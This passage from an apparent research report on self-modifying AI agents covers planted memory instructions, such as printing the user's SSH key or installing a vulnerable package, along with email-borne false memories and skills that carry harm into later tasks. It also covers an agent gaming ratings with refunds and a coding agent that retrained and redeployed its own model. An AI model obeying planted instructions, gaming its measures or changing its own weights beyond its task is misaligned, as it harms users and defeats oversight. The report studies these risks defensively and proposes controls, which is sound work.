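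Because the researchers wrote the histories to reward the wrong action, the 71.8% measures how readily an agent follows a misleading record, not how often such a record arises. A simulation suggests how one can arise. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it with ten questions after every ten rounds. Its safety stayed about the same until round 60, when it collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings.

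Adding one sentence to the prompt that told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules helped somewhat. The rate of harmful actions in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The share of harmful requests the coding agent fulfilled fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, still far above the original 0.6%.

### Instructions planted in memory

Anyone who can write to an agent's memory can try to control what it does later. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested this on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with two models. They built a workspace for an invented software engineer and planted one of three rules in its files:

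- Every new Python file must include code that prints the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The rule described this as a license audit.
- Before running tests, the agent must install an old version of a software package with known security flaws.
- Any financial advice must recommend an Amex credit card.

The user then asked for something ordinary, such as a search algorithm or advice on everyday spending. The first three columns of figures show how often the agent obeyed the planted rule in ten trials. The last column shows how often the rule was still in the files after three sessions in a row in a separate experiment, averaged over the three rules.

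| Model | Print the SSH key | Install the unsafe package | Recommend the card | Rule still present after three sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% | 73.3% |

With ten trials, a result of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%. Each rule was also in a different file, so the columns don't show which kind of rule or file is most dangerous. The agent loads the first file automatically at the start of a session, so changing it is more like editing a prompt than writing a memory entry.

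Some models resisted a harmful instruction but didn't remove it. Opus 4.7 recognized the credit-card rule as an attack and ignored it, but usually asked the user before deleting anything, so the rule stayed in place for any weaker model that might use the workspace later. GPT-5.2 never installed the unsafe package, but it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace and told the user to install the package. A harmful result can also make the next one more likely. When Haiku 4.5 encountered the SSH rule twice, it obeyed in 60% of first sessions and 100% of later ones, apparently because it found the key-printing code already in the project and assumed it was normal practice.

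Gadgil and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already changed the files. In early attempts, they found it hard to make the agents overwrite their own memory through untrusted content. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), however, describes a run in which such an attack worked. The agent OpenClaw, running on GPT-5.4, checked its user's email and found a message that was disguised as a note from the user and contained a false memory. The agent saved the false memory in the user's profile and left the message out of its summary. This is a single successful run chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the attack works.

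Unwanted instructions can also come from the model itself. According to Popular AI's *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had written unauthorized instructions into the summaries they used to continue long tasks.

### Skills that carry harm into later tasks

Many agents turn a successful task into a skill document for later use. If the task succeeded in a harmful way, the skill can preserve the harm. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone saves work to a project. The script sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to a "team" address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard hooks in a new copy of the project,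 and the agent installs one that sends out the files.

The researchers tested four agents with several methods of writing skills, for a total of 21 combinations, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through 25 series of tasks. Each series had nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skills from earlier work.

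Agents in all 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills. In 19 combinations they retrieved those skills in the new session, and in 15 they did harm there. The average rate of harm there was 13.1%, compared with almost zero for agents that wrote no skills. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the rate fell to 1.5%. In two combinations that they studied more closely, the first three malicious tasks were enough to raise the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and all nine raised it to 41.3%.

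*EvoSkill Injection* (2026) reports that planting malicious skills in an agent called ExpeL increased refusals much more than harmful responses. Refusals rose from 16.2% to 51.0%, as the agent turned down requests it had previously answered, while harmful responses rose from 8.8% to 15.2%.

Like the coding agent's saved strategies, practice on harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents refined their skills using feedback only from harmless tasks. They got better at those tasks but also carried out more harmful requests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) traces similar losses of safety to memories that describe how to act but not when to stop. For example, instructions for lighting something may be harmless in general but dangerous in a particular home.

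These findings fit Mao and colleagues' low figure of 1.5%, because that figure counts harm done during harmless tasks. Practice on ordinary work seems to make agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, while rarely making them do harm unprompted. A deployer who tests an edited agent only on ordinary tasks would therefore miss most of this change.

Checking skills reduces the harm. Mao and colleagues built a system that cuts unsafe passages from new skills and retires skills that later cause harm. With two skill-writing methods on OpenClaw, it lowered harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed there fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, the harm rate was 5.3% and the completion rate was 52.0%. With SecureClaw, an existing rule-based security tool, the harm rate was 4.7% and the completion rate was 60.0%, the highest of the three.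 Each percentage comes from 150 tasks, so the three systems differ by only one or two harmful results.

### Edits that are harmful only together

Suppose the booking assistant adds a rule to its prompt that the user's colleagues may ask for anything in its notes. Separately, it saves the user's card number there to speed up payments. Each edit is harmless on its own, but together they let any colleague who asks get the card number.

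Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for edits that are safe alone but harmful together. They put edits to memory, prompts, skills and tools into a single harness running on Qwen3-32B, with no attacker involved. For each pair of edits to different components, they ran the original agent, the agent with each edit alone, and the agent with both. They kept only pairs in which the original agent was safe and each edit alone was both safe and useful, then counted how often the two edits together caused harm.

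| Test | Pairs that qualified | Harmful together | Sets of three that qualified | Harmful only when all three were present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The rates differ so much because the tests choose their pairs differently, so none of the rates predicts how often a given agent's edits will clash. But the tests do show that an agent can become harmful even when a gate correctly approves each edit on its own.

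Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has *n* entries in each of *d* kinds of component, the number of ways to combine entries from at least two kinds is

Σ C(*d*, *k*) · *n*ᵏ, summed over *k* = 2, …, *d*

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* kinds from *d*. With ten entries each in memory, instructions and tools, this gives 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations, and one more memory entry adds 120. If the agent may edit only memory and instructions, and the tools stay fixed, there are 100 combinations of edited entries. If it may edit only memory, there are none across components, though two memory entries can still conflict. Narrowing the edit space therefore reduces this risk faster than it reduces the number of edits.

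Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoid the full list with a program that records which entries might interact and checks a combination just before the agent takes an action that depends on it. The program lowered the failure rate to at most 1.27% on each test while checking only 20% to 34% of actions.

### A coding agent that replaced its own model

An agent with wide access may change itself even when nobody has set up a self-editing system. The AI security company Irregular studied such a case in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026). One model with downloadable weights powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated ordinary requests into an invented query language and at first got none of the test queries right.

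The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect results and asked it to fix the problem. They didn't mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code and tests, the model's weights, training tools and the deployment system. It traced the errors to the model, retrained it, and deployed the new version to run both the application and future copies of the agent.

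Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they completed the whole replacement less reliably. They were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the fault in the application's code.

Retraining was a reasonable repair for a model that had never seen an invented language. The experiment is therefore evidence only that an agent told to fix a problem may use any available method, not that this agent wanted to change itself.

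A deployer who runs their own model must therefore include its weights, the training tools and the system that puts models into service when auditing what an agent can reach, even though none of these belongs to the harness. The weights need particular care because any change to them affects every agent and application that loads them. Irregular recommends controlling whether an agent may modify the model at all and who evaluates and approves the result. Removing the agent's write access to the live model would have stopped the replacement, however strongly the agent favored retraining.

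### How to tell the four causes apart

**Outside attack.** Good records can reveal where a planted instruction came from. *MemHarmBench* (2026) separates three events: the agent encounters the instruction, keeps it in memory, and later applies it to a decision. To tell them apart, a deployer needs to log what the agent read, every change to its memory, and which entries each later task loaded. The chat alone is not enough. In the OpenClaw case, the user saw an ordinary email summary, while the log of the agent's actions showed the change to the profile.

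Forbidding free-text memory removes one way to plant instructions in an agent. If the booking assistant could store only a preferred meeting length in minutes, an attacker could give it the wrong length but not a command. Forbidding code edits while allowing free-text memory does much less, because none of the rules in *Bad Memory* required the agent to edit its harness's code. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that blocking a harmful action usually leaves the memory that prompted it in place. Someone still has to delete that entry and every copy the agent has made of it.

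When the cause is an **honest error**, the records look normal because the request was legitimate and the edit did what the agent intended. The fault appears only with an unusual input, such as the archive with misleading file names. The best evidence comes from comparing how the old and new versions of the tool handle that input. If the old version handles it safely and the new one doesn't, the edit caused the fault.

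Tier restrictions help most against honest errors. An agent that can't write tools can't add security flaws to them, and an agent limited to typed patches can add only the flaws that the patch operations allow. For example, an unpacking tool whose declared effects limit it to one folder can't overwrite files elsewhere, even if its author forgot to check the file names. But type checks can't catch a false memory entry, which can also be an honest error.

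An agent may edit itself to pursue the wrong measure, so that its score improves while something the score leaves out gets worse. Sudden gains therefore deserve as much suspicion as sudden losses. In the customer-service simulation, a deployer who tracked only ratings would have seen an improvement at round 60, but counting refunds would have revealed the problem.

Narrower tiers limit how an agent can raise a flawed score, but they don't fix the flaw. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent had to edit code to remove the markers its checker relied on, while the refund agent could raise its score using only its memory.

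**Slow drift** is hard to spot in a log of approvals because no single edit looks wrong. Tests that compare the current agent with the original should include harmful requests that both should refuse. Comparing the complete list of prompts, memories, tools and permissions with the original list also helps. Wei and colleagues note that versions of text and code can be compared directly, whereas explaining a difference between two sets of weights can take further experiments.

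*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent's tool library can drift. The agent adopts a tool with hidden malicious code, drops a safety tool because it doesn't improve results, and later combines tools that were safe separately. A fixed set of tools prevents the first two steps, but not the third if the agent learns a new way to combine tools from its memory.

A single case can have several causes. The skills in *Practice Makes Unsafe* began with malicious requests, but they spread because the skill-writing methods saved whatever worked.

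### Is a narrower tier safer?

The table lists the studies that measured harm from one kind of change. None included agents that could only switch installed tools on and off, or only apply typed patches.

| What changed | Model | Harm measured | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful code requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Memory, with misleading histories | Seven models | Actions against the user or business | 0% | 71.8% | Shao and colleagues |
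| Skill documents, after malicious tasks | MiniMax-M2.7 | Harm during harmless tasks | Near 0% | 13.1% | Mao and colleagues |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful code requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | Shao and colleagues |
| Tool code | Eight models | Unsafe reuse of a tool | Not measured | 65.5% | Shao and colleagues |

These figures don't rise steadily from narrow tiers to wide ones, but they can't show that narrow tiers are equally dangerous. Only the first and fourth rows use the same test, and which change did more harm depends on the measure. The workflow change raised fulfilled requests more, by 28.7 points against 20.0 for memory, but the memory change reduced refusals more, by 45.0 points against 30.7. The two agents also ran on different models, and their rates of fulfilled requests differed by 53.8 points before any edit, which is more than either edit changed them.

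The rest of the harness affects how often self-made edits cause harm, even when the model and the kind of edit are the same. One skill-writing method, AutoSkill, led to harm in 14.7% of new-session tasks on OpenClaw and 29.3% on Codex. If two tiers were tested on different agents, a gap of that size could therefore come from the agents rather than the tiers.

At every tier, the severity of the harm also depends on the agent's privileges. A planted memory could get Claude Code to install an unsafe package only because the agent was allowed to run commands.

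The evidence supports "narrower is safer" in a limited sense. Restricting an agent to a narrower tier of changes removes some ways it can do harm, provided no installed tool restores them. It prevents new flaws in tools, leaves fewer combinations to check and, in Irregular's setting, would have kept the agent away from the model's weights. But the studies don't show that agents that can change only their memory or prompts do harm less often, and those tiers give little protection against planted instructions or misleading measures of success.

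A fair test would use separate copies of one agent, all with the same model, harness and privileges. The copies would make the same number of edits in each tier, except for one copy that made none. The test would measure both harm during ordinary tasks and compliance with harmful requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues already have much of this setup, since they tested edits to memory, prompts, skills and tools on one model in one harness. They discarded edits that were unsafe on their own because they were looking for harmful combinations. Counting those discarded edits by component, as a share of all the edits tested, would be a useful first comparison.

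## Deciding whether a good record justifies wider edit rights

Even without a fair comparison of harm between tiers, a deployer can gather evidence about a particular agent through staged widening, which grants the agent wider edit rights if its record in a narrow tier is good. How well this works depends on how similar the edits in one tier are to those in the next.

### The argument for staged widening

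The argument has five premises:

1. Mistakes in a narrow tier are cheap, so the deployer can afford to learn from them.
2. Operators who deal with those mistakes learn to diagnose and reverse bad edits.
3. The agent's proposals test the gate before anything important depends on it.
4. After enough edits, the record shows how often accepted edits cause serious harm.
5. An agent with a low rate of harm in one tier will also have a low rate in the next.

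It concludes that the deployer should permit the next tier once the record is long and clean enough.

Mistakes in a narrow tier can still do damage. Shao and colleagues' coding agent became much less likely to refuse harmful requests after changing only its memory. Limited privileges do more than a narrow tier to limit the harm from early mistakes. Operators learn from the early stages, but some of what they learn won't apply to later ones. Someone who has reviewed prompt edits for a year knows how to read the logs and restore an old version, but may never have looked for a timing fault in a control loop.

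A clean record is evidence that a gate works only if some of the proposals were bad. If a gate rejects 200 of 500 proposals and the other 300 do no harm, the gate is responsible for much of the clean record. But its checks may be useless in the next tier. For example, a filter that removes commands from memory entries can't detect faults in rewritten code.

### What 300 clean edits can show

Suppose the booking assistant has made 300 edits without a serious failure. Let *p* be the chance that an accepted edit causes one. If the edits are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

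*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If an assistant has made about 300 edits without a failure, the deployer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For *n* clean edits, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean edits.

A limit of 1% is still fairly high, since it allows an average of three serious failures in the next 300 edits. One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the deployer would then need 473 edits in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

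After a failure, the deployer can't simply fix the fault and start counting again, because an agent with a constant failure rate of 1% will eventually make 300 clean edits in a row. On average this takes about 1,900 edits, including 19 failures. A new count is legitimate if the repair really changed the agent, but the deployer needs separate evidence that it did.

The bound also covers only failures that somebody notices. If operators miss half of all failures, the true rate could be 2%. Some failures take a long time to appear, like the unsafe Git hook in Mao and colleagues' example.

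It is also doubtful that the edits are independent, because an agent tends to repeat itself. If the 300 edits are variations on 30 ideas, and each idea either always works or always fails, the deployer has only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

### Edits that the new tier adds

The calculation also assumes that future edits come from the same source as past ones. Widening the tier deliberately breaks this assumption.

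Suppose the assistant earned its record with prompt edits and may now rewrite code as well. If 20% of its edits are now code edits, with an unknown failure rate *r*, its overall failure rate is

0.8*p* + 0.2*r*

The record limits *p* to 1% but puts no limit on *r*. In the worst case, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%. Even the limit on *p* may no longer hold, because the assistant can use prompt edits for new purposes, such as telling the model when to call a tool the assistant has just written.

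In their theory of self-editing, Cai and colleagues prove that guaranteed gains add up over a series of edits if the model, the scoring rule and the distribution of tasks stay the same. When the tasks change, they subtract an allowance for the accumulated change, and this allowance can easily cancel the gain. Replacing a tenth of the tasks can change an agent's average score by up to 10 points, more than Lin and colleagues' agent gained in its whole campaign. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which one successful edit leaves the agent unable to produce another that meets the target, so a good record doesn't guarantee further progress even within a tier.

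A record from one tier can still help predict failures in another if failures in both tiers have a common cause. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent causes a serious failure in 0.1% of prompt edits and 1% of code edits, while a careless agent does so in 2% of prompt edits and 20% of code edits. With no record, the expected failure rate for code edits is 10.5%. A careful agent has a 74% chance of making 300 prompt edits without a serious failure, and a careless one has a 0.2% chance. After such a record, the probability that the assistant is careless falls to 0.3%, and the expected failure rate for its code edits falls to about 1.1%.

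This result depends on the assumption that an agent careful with prompts is also careful with code. If the two are unrelated, the estimate for code stays at 10.5% however long the record of prompt edits gets. Existing studies of harm from self-made edits don't show how strong the connection is. The most direct remedy is to have the agent propose code edits in a sandbox and build a separate record of those.

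### What can change after the record is complete

An agent may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. An imitation payment service might contain round amounts and invented names, and a model could have learned in training to be careful around them. The sandbox record would then make the agent look safer than it is, even without any deception. Deployers can reduce this problem by building trials from copies of real tasks and including low-stakes real work in the record, but an agent might also tell low stakes from high ones. Limits enforced outside the harness protect better because they don't depend on what the agent infers about its situation.

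A new base model can let an agent do more with the same tier of edit rights. An assistant with a shell and a writable memory could always save scripts for itself, but a stronger model's scripts are more likely to work. Behavior can also change abruptly between model versions. In Gadgil and colleagues' tests of planted instructions, GPT-5.2 never installed the unsafe package, but GPT-5.5 usually did.

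Models may change too quickly for a deployer to treat each new one as a new agent and restart its record. At ten edits a week, 300 edits take 30 weeks. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much last year as they previously would have in two years. To save time, a deployer can run the new model on stored cases from the old record, or keep the old model for proposing edits and use the new one only for tasks. The second option still requires fresh tests, because an edit written for one model may affect another differently.

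Commercial pressure makes it hard to withdraw wider edit rights. Once customers rely on tools the agent wrote, returning it to a narrower tier means taking those tools away or paying engineers to maintain them. Competitors add to the pressure. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes the choice of whether to start a process of AI systems building better AI systems as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A business deciding whether to widen its agent's permissions is in a similar position on a smaller scale. Competition can also make a record harder for outsiders to check. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help other companies. One partial remedy is to grant wider rights for a fixed period, so that they lapse unless someone makes a case for renewing them.

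Finally, some harms can't be undone, and for these a limit of 1% may be far too high. Suppose each edit to the booking assistant is worth $50, but a serious failure leaks customer records and costs $100,000. At a 1% failure rate, the expected loss is $1,000 per edit. The edits break even at a rate of 0.05%, and confirming a rate that low would take about 6,000 clean edits. Keeping the customer records behind a separate authorization is usually more practical, because the agent's edit rights can then expand without expanding its access to those records.

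### Linux's eBPF: widening as the checker improves

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, offers a precedent. A faulty kernel change can crash a machine or give an attacker control of it. Yet operators often want to change the kernel, and installing a new one on a large fleet of servers can take weeks or months. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that solved this problem. Since December 2014, eBPF has let users load small programs into a running kernel. A checker called the verifier first examines each program without running it. The kernel then attaches accepted programs to chosen events, such as the arrival of a network packet. The programs affect the rest of the system mainly through approved kernel functions called helpers, and each type of program may call only some of these.

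Such programs are now allowed to do much more than before. An older system, classic BPF, only filtered network packets. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) explains that classic BPF had two registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation, while eBPF has ten. eBPF's instructions include arithmetic, jumps, function calls and operations for safely changing shared memory.

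Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* describes the early verifier, which rejected any program that contained a loop or exceeded 4,096 instructions. A program with no loops is certain to finish. But users got around the size limit, and in March 2019 a kernel developer submitted a patch that removed it for privileged users (Starovoitov, 2019). The verifier would now accept a program of any practical length if it could finish analyzing it within 1 million instructions. Starovoitov wrote that acceptance would depend only on the "smartness" of the verifier, which would keep improving.

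The new limit caps the work of checking a program rather than its length. Each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths through the program, so 20 branches in a row can produce more than a million. According to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), the kernel still enforces the old limit of 4,096 instructions for unprivileged users.

Linux brought loops back to eBPF in stages. Linux 5.3 allowed loops with a fixed bound. Linux 5.17 added a helper that can repeat a piece of code up to about 8 million times. *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* explains that this is possible because the loop runs inside the helper, outside the instruction limit. According to *SoK*, a review of eBPF's memory safety by Huang, Sampson and colleagues, support for another kind of loop added 595 lines to the verifier in 2023. By Linux 6.11 the verifier had more than 22,000 lines, 11 times as many as at the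 start.

A larger checker could contain more bugs. *Code-Survey* (2024), which used a language model to analyze the code's history, counted 425 bugs in the verifier's main file, three times as many as in any other eBPF file. The number of verifier bugs closely followed the number of instruction-related changes, although busy periods of development would tend to increase both.

To save work, the verifier skips a path if it seems equivalent to one already checked. This shortcut led to a bug, CVE-2023-2163, in which the verifier did not account for one register's value depending on another's, so it skipped unsafe paths. An attacker could use the bug to read and write kernel memory at will. Huang and colleagues also count 325 memory bugs that an automated tester had found in eBPF since 2016, more than half of them since 2023, all triggered by programs the verifier had accepted.

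Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *eBPF Security in the Wild* that most of eBPF's vulnerabilities are in the runtime, where accepted programs interact with the rest of the kernel, and fewer are in the verifier. The two studies are compatible, because a verifier can work as designed and still accept a program that exposes a fault elsewhere. One way a program can do this is by using helpers. Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Kernel extension verification is untenable* that developers have added helpers to get around the verifier's limits, and that a verified program can use them to break every guarantee the verifier is supposed to give. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, which an agent's tools can also create.

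The restrictions also caused problems for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) reports that the verifier rejected some safe code and that developers had to split one program, BMC, into seven parts to satisfy it. Replacing the verifier might not help much. *SafeBPF* (2024) discusses a proposal to rely instead on the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, but notes that this would mean trusting about 1.6 million lines of code.

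Despite these bugs, Gbadamosi and colleagues regard eBPF as mature and safe, and its wide use suggests that many operators agree. But Starovoitov removed the size limit because the verifier could now check longer programs, not because earlier programs had behaved well. The precedent therefore supports widening an agent's edit space when the gate can handle the new edits. It also suggests that the extended gate needs fresh testing, since each addition can bring new bugs. Even then, an agent's gate has a harder job than the verifier, which only checks whether a program is safe. The gate must also judge whether an edit is useful and predict how a language model will respond to text.

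### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get future changes approved in advance. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness requires a new submission. A law passed in December 2022 allows the agency to authorize a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without another submission.

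FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, which the FDA's 2025 version keeps:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes that it can test, explains the reason for each, and states whether software or people will put them into effect.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and update devices. The acceptance criteria must be fixed in advance.
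- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

Several details address problems that self-editing agents also have. The maker should compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version, which helps reveal slow drift. If a change fails its tests and the maker can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the maker must record the failure and abandon the change. Test data must stay separate from training data. The FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically, but suggests that makers define boundaries for them.

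The agency illustrates the limits of a plan with invented devices:

| Device | Change covered by the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on two more smartphones that meet the camera requirements | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
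| Ventilator software | Retraining for a group of patients named in the plan | The same retraining, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube software | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

After retraining, the patient monitor could predict instability without losing sensitivity or raising more false alarms. The maker still needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. An improvement can therefore fall outside the plan even if the device performs well on all of the plan's tests.

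All changes must keep the device within its intended use. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too, so the maker can't loosen its own acceptance criteria. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it or go to court.

These plans resemble typed patches with a fixed gate more than staged widening. A clean history under one plan doesn't entitle the maker to a broader one. The FDA reviews the proposed changes and the methods for testing them, although it says its own experience with such plans will influence what it accepts. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorized plans in all three of its main review pathways. That is good evidence that companies can describe useful changes in advance, but it doesn't show how often devices changed under a plan have harmed patients. An agent also proposes edits that nobody foresaw,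 and such a plan would exclude many of the most valuable ones.

### Three alternatives to widening in stages

A deployer can keep the agent in **a fixed narrow tier** indefinitely. The agent's record then stays relevant as long as the model and tasks stay the same, because future edits will resemble past ones. Nobody has to extend the gate or resist pressure to allow wider edits. The agent misses out on the performance that wider edits would have added, although engineers can recover some of it by installing good tools themselves. This is probably the best policy if most of the agent's remaining failures come from missing facts or unclear rules.

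Another option is to grant **code rights from the start, behind a strong gate**. Supporters can argue that months of prompt edits are weak evidence about code, so the agent may as well start producing the relevant evidence at once. Certifying a given gain also takes no more fresh tasks for code than for prompts, and code allows some proofs that prompts don't. But the gate has to work the first time, and experts have maintained eBPF's checker for years and still found serious holes in it. This policy suits research systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and agents with little authority, where an undetected bad edit can do only limited damage.

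The third alternative is **human approval of every edit**, as in MOSS. A person can notice a harm that no test covers and can ask why the agent wants a change. But reviewing 30 edits a day at ten minutes each takes five hours. If 2% of proposals are harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of them lets through an average of 0.6 harmful edits in 300, while a hurried reviewer who catches half lets through three. Reviewers who look at edits one at a time can also miss a harmful series, like the one Gertler and colleagues imagined. Approval is most useful when edits are rare or when an edit would give the agent new authority.

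A deployer can combine these policies with staged widening. For example, it could let the agent write memory entries automatically, require approval for typed patches and confine code edits to a sandbox.

### Thresholds for recursive self-improvement

If an agent's edit rights widen in stages, the widening needs a limit, or a long enough good record would eventually justify any permission. The debate about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones, is about such a limit for the whole industry.

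There is no agreed definition of recursive self-improvement on which to base a threshold. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only fully autonomous work. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish it from routine AI development and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Conitzer argues that no clear frameworks exist even for thinking about its likely outcomes.

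Autonomy is one possible threshold, but it can mislead when applied literally to harnesses. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor without human involvement. A booking assistant that tidies its memory subject to an automatic check might meet this definition, while a system that retrains its own model would not if a person clicked "approve" each time.

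A threshold could instead depend on how much of the research AI does, or how fast models improve. Fortune reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, where "leads" means that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores to AI assistance, though with substantial uncertainty. These measures help track a company, but they show a change in pace only after it has happened and don't indicate which permission to withdraw.

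*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, calls for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) attributes the danger to a lack of human control rather than to crossing the threshold itself.

For someone deploying a single agent, the most practical threshold therefore depends on what its edits can affect. Letting the agent alter a model's weights or training deserves a separate decision, however good its record, and so does letting it alter how anyone tests later edits. In either case, the agent could affect its successors in ways the existing gate wasn't built to check. Irregular's coding agent, which replaced its own model, would have crossed the first of these thresholds without anyone formally widening its permissions.

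### When widening is sound

Widening an agent's tier is sound if all of these conditions hold:

1. **There is something to gain.** The agent's failure log contains faults that the current tier can't fix and the next one can.
2. **The evidence comes from the new tier.** The agent has proposed enough edits of the new kind in realistic trials, with the same model and similar tasks, to limit their failure rate to a level the deployer can accept.
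3. **The gate has faced bad edits of the new kind.** It has rejected nearly all of a varied set, including edits that are harmful only in combination.
4. **The protected parts stay out of reach.** A new audit shows that the agent still can't change its evaluator, gate, logs, permissions, spending limits or means of being stopped.
5. **The worst likely failure is affordable.** Actions that can't be undone require an authorization that the agent's edits can't supply.
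6. **The permission can end.** The deployer has decided in advance what will cancel it, including a change of model, and has given someone the power to cancel it despite the commercial cost.

A good record in the old tier satisfies none of these conditions on its own. It helps meet the second if there is reason to think both kinds of failure share a cause, and it shows that the operators can run the process.

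The booking assistant could plausibly meet all six for a move from memory writes to typed patches that only add preconditions. These patches use few operations, a program can check them, and the deployer can collect trial patches from past failures. A later move to arbitrary code would be much harder to justify. If only 10 of the assistant's 100 failures came from its control loop, an engineer could probably repair the loop faster than the deployer could collect 300 trial rewrites.

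## Carrying out a staged widening and reversing it

The conditions for widening are easier to apply with numbers. The example here and all its figures are invented. An online shop has a customer-support agent that handles 10,000 conversations a week. The agent answers questions, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds of up to $50 through a separate payment service. Customers reopen 8% of conversations (800 a week) by coming back with the same problem within seven days. Each reopened conversation costs the shop $6 in staff time.

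Staff looked at 200 reopened conversations to find the narrowest edit that could have prevented each reopening. In 110 the agent lacked a fact, in 40 its instructions were unclear, in 30 a tool lacked a check or had a bad setting, and in 20 the control code was at fault. At those proportions, the four causes account for about 440, 160, 120 and 80 reopened conversations a week.

### Four stages and their limits

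| Stage | What the agent may do | What stays closed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory | Write short entries about products, deliveries and shop policy | The prompt, tools and code |
| 2. Prompt | Also reword the section on handling enquiries | The sections on refunds, privacy and identity checks |
| 3. Typed patches | Also add preconditions to tools, and change time limits and retries within fixed ranges | Existing preconditions and all code |
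| 4. Code patches | Also change the files that route messages and format replies | The code for refunds, identity checks and customer records |

Throughout the widening, the agent cannot change the model's weights, the evaluator, the gate, the logs, its permissions, its spending limits or the means of stopping it. Before each stage, the shop repeats its audit of the edits the agent could make and checks that the gate rejects all 59 edits in a varied set known to be bad.

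| Stage | Entry test | Trial traffic | Observation period | Event that narrows the rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 trial entries without a serious error | 5% | 1 week, plus 1 to count reopened conversations | Four entries withdrawn in a week, or one that exposes customer data or causes wrong payments |
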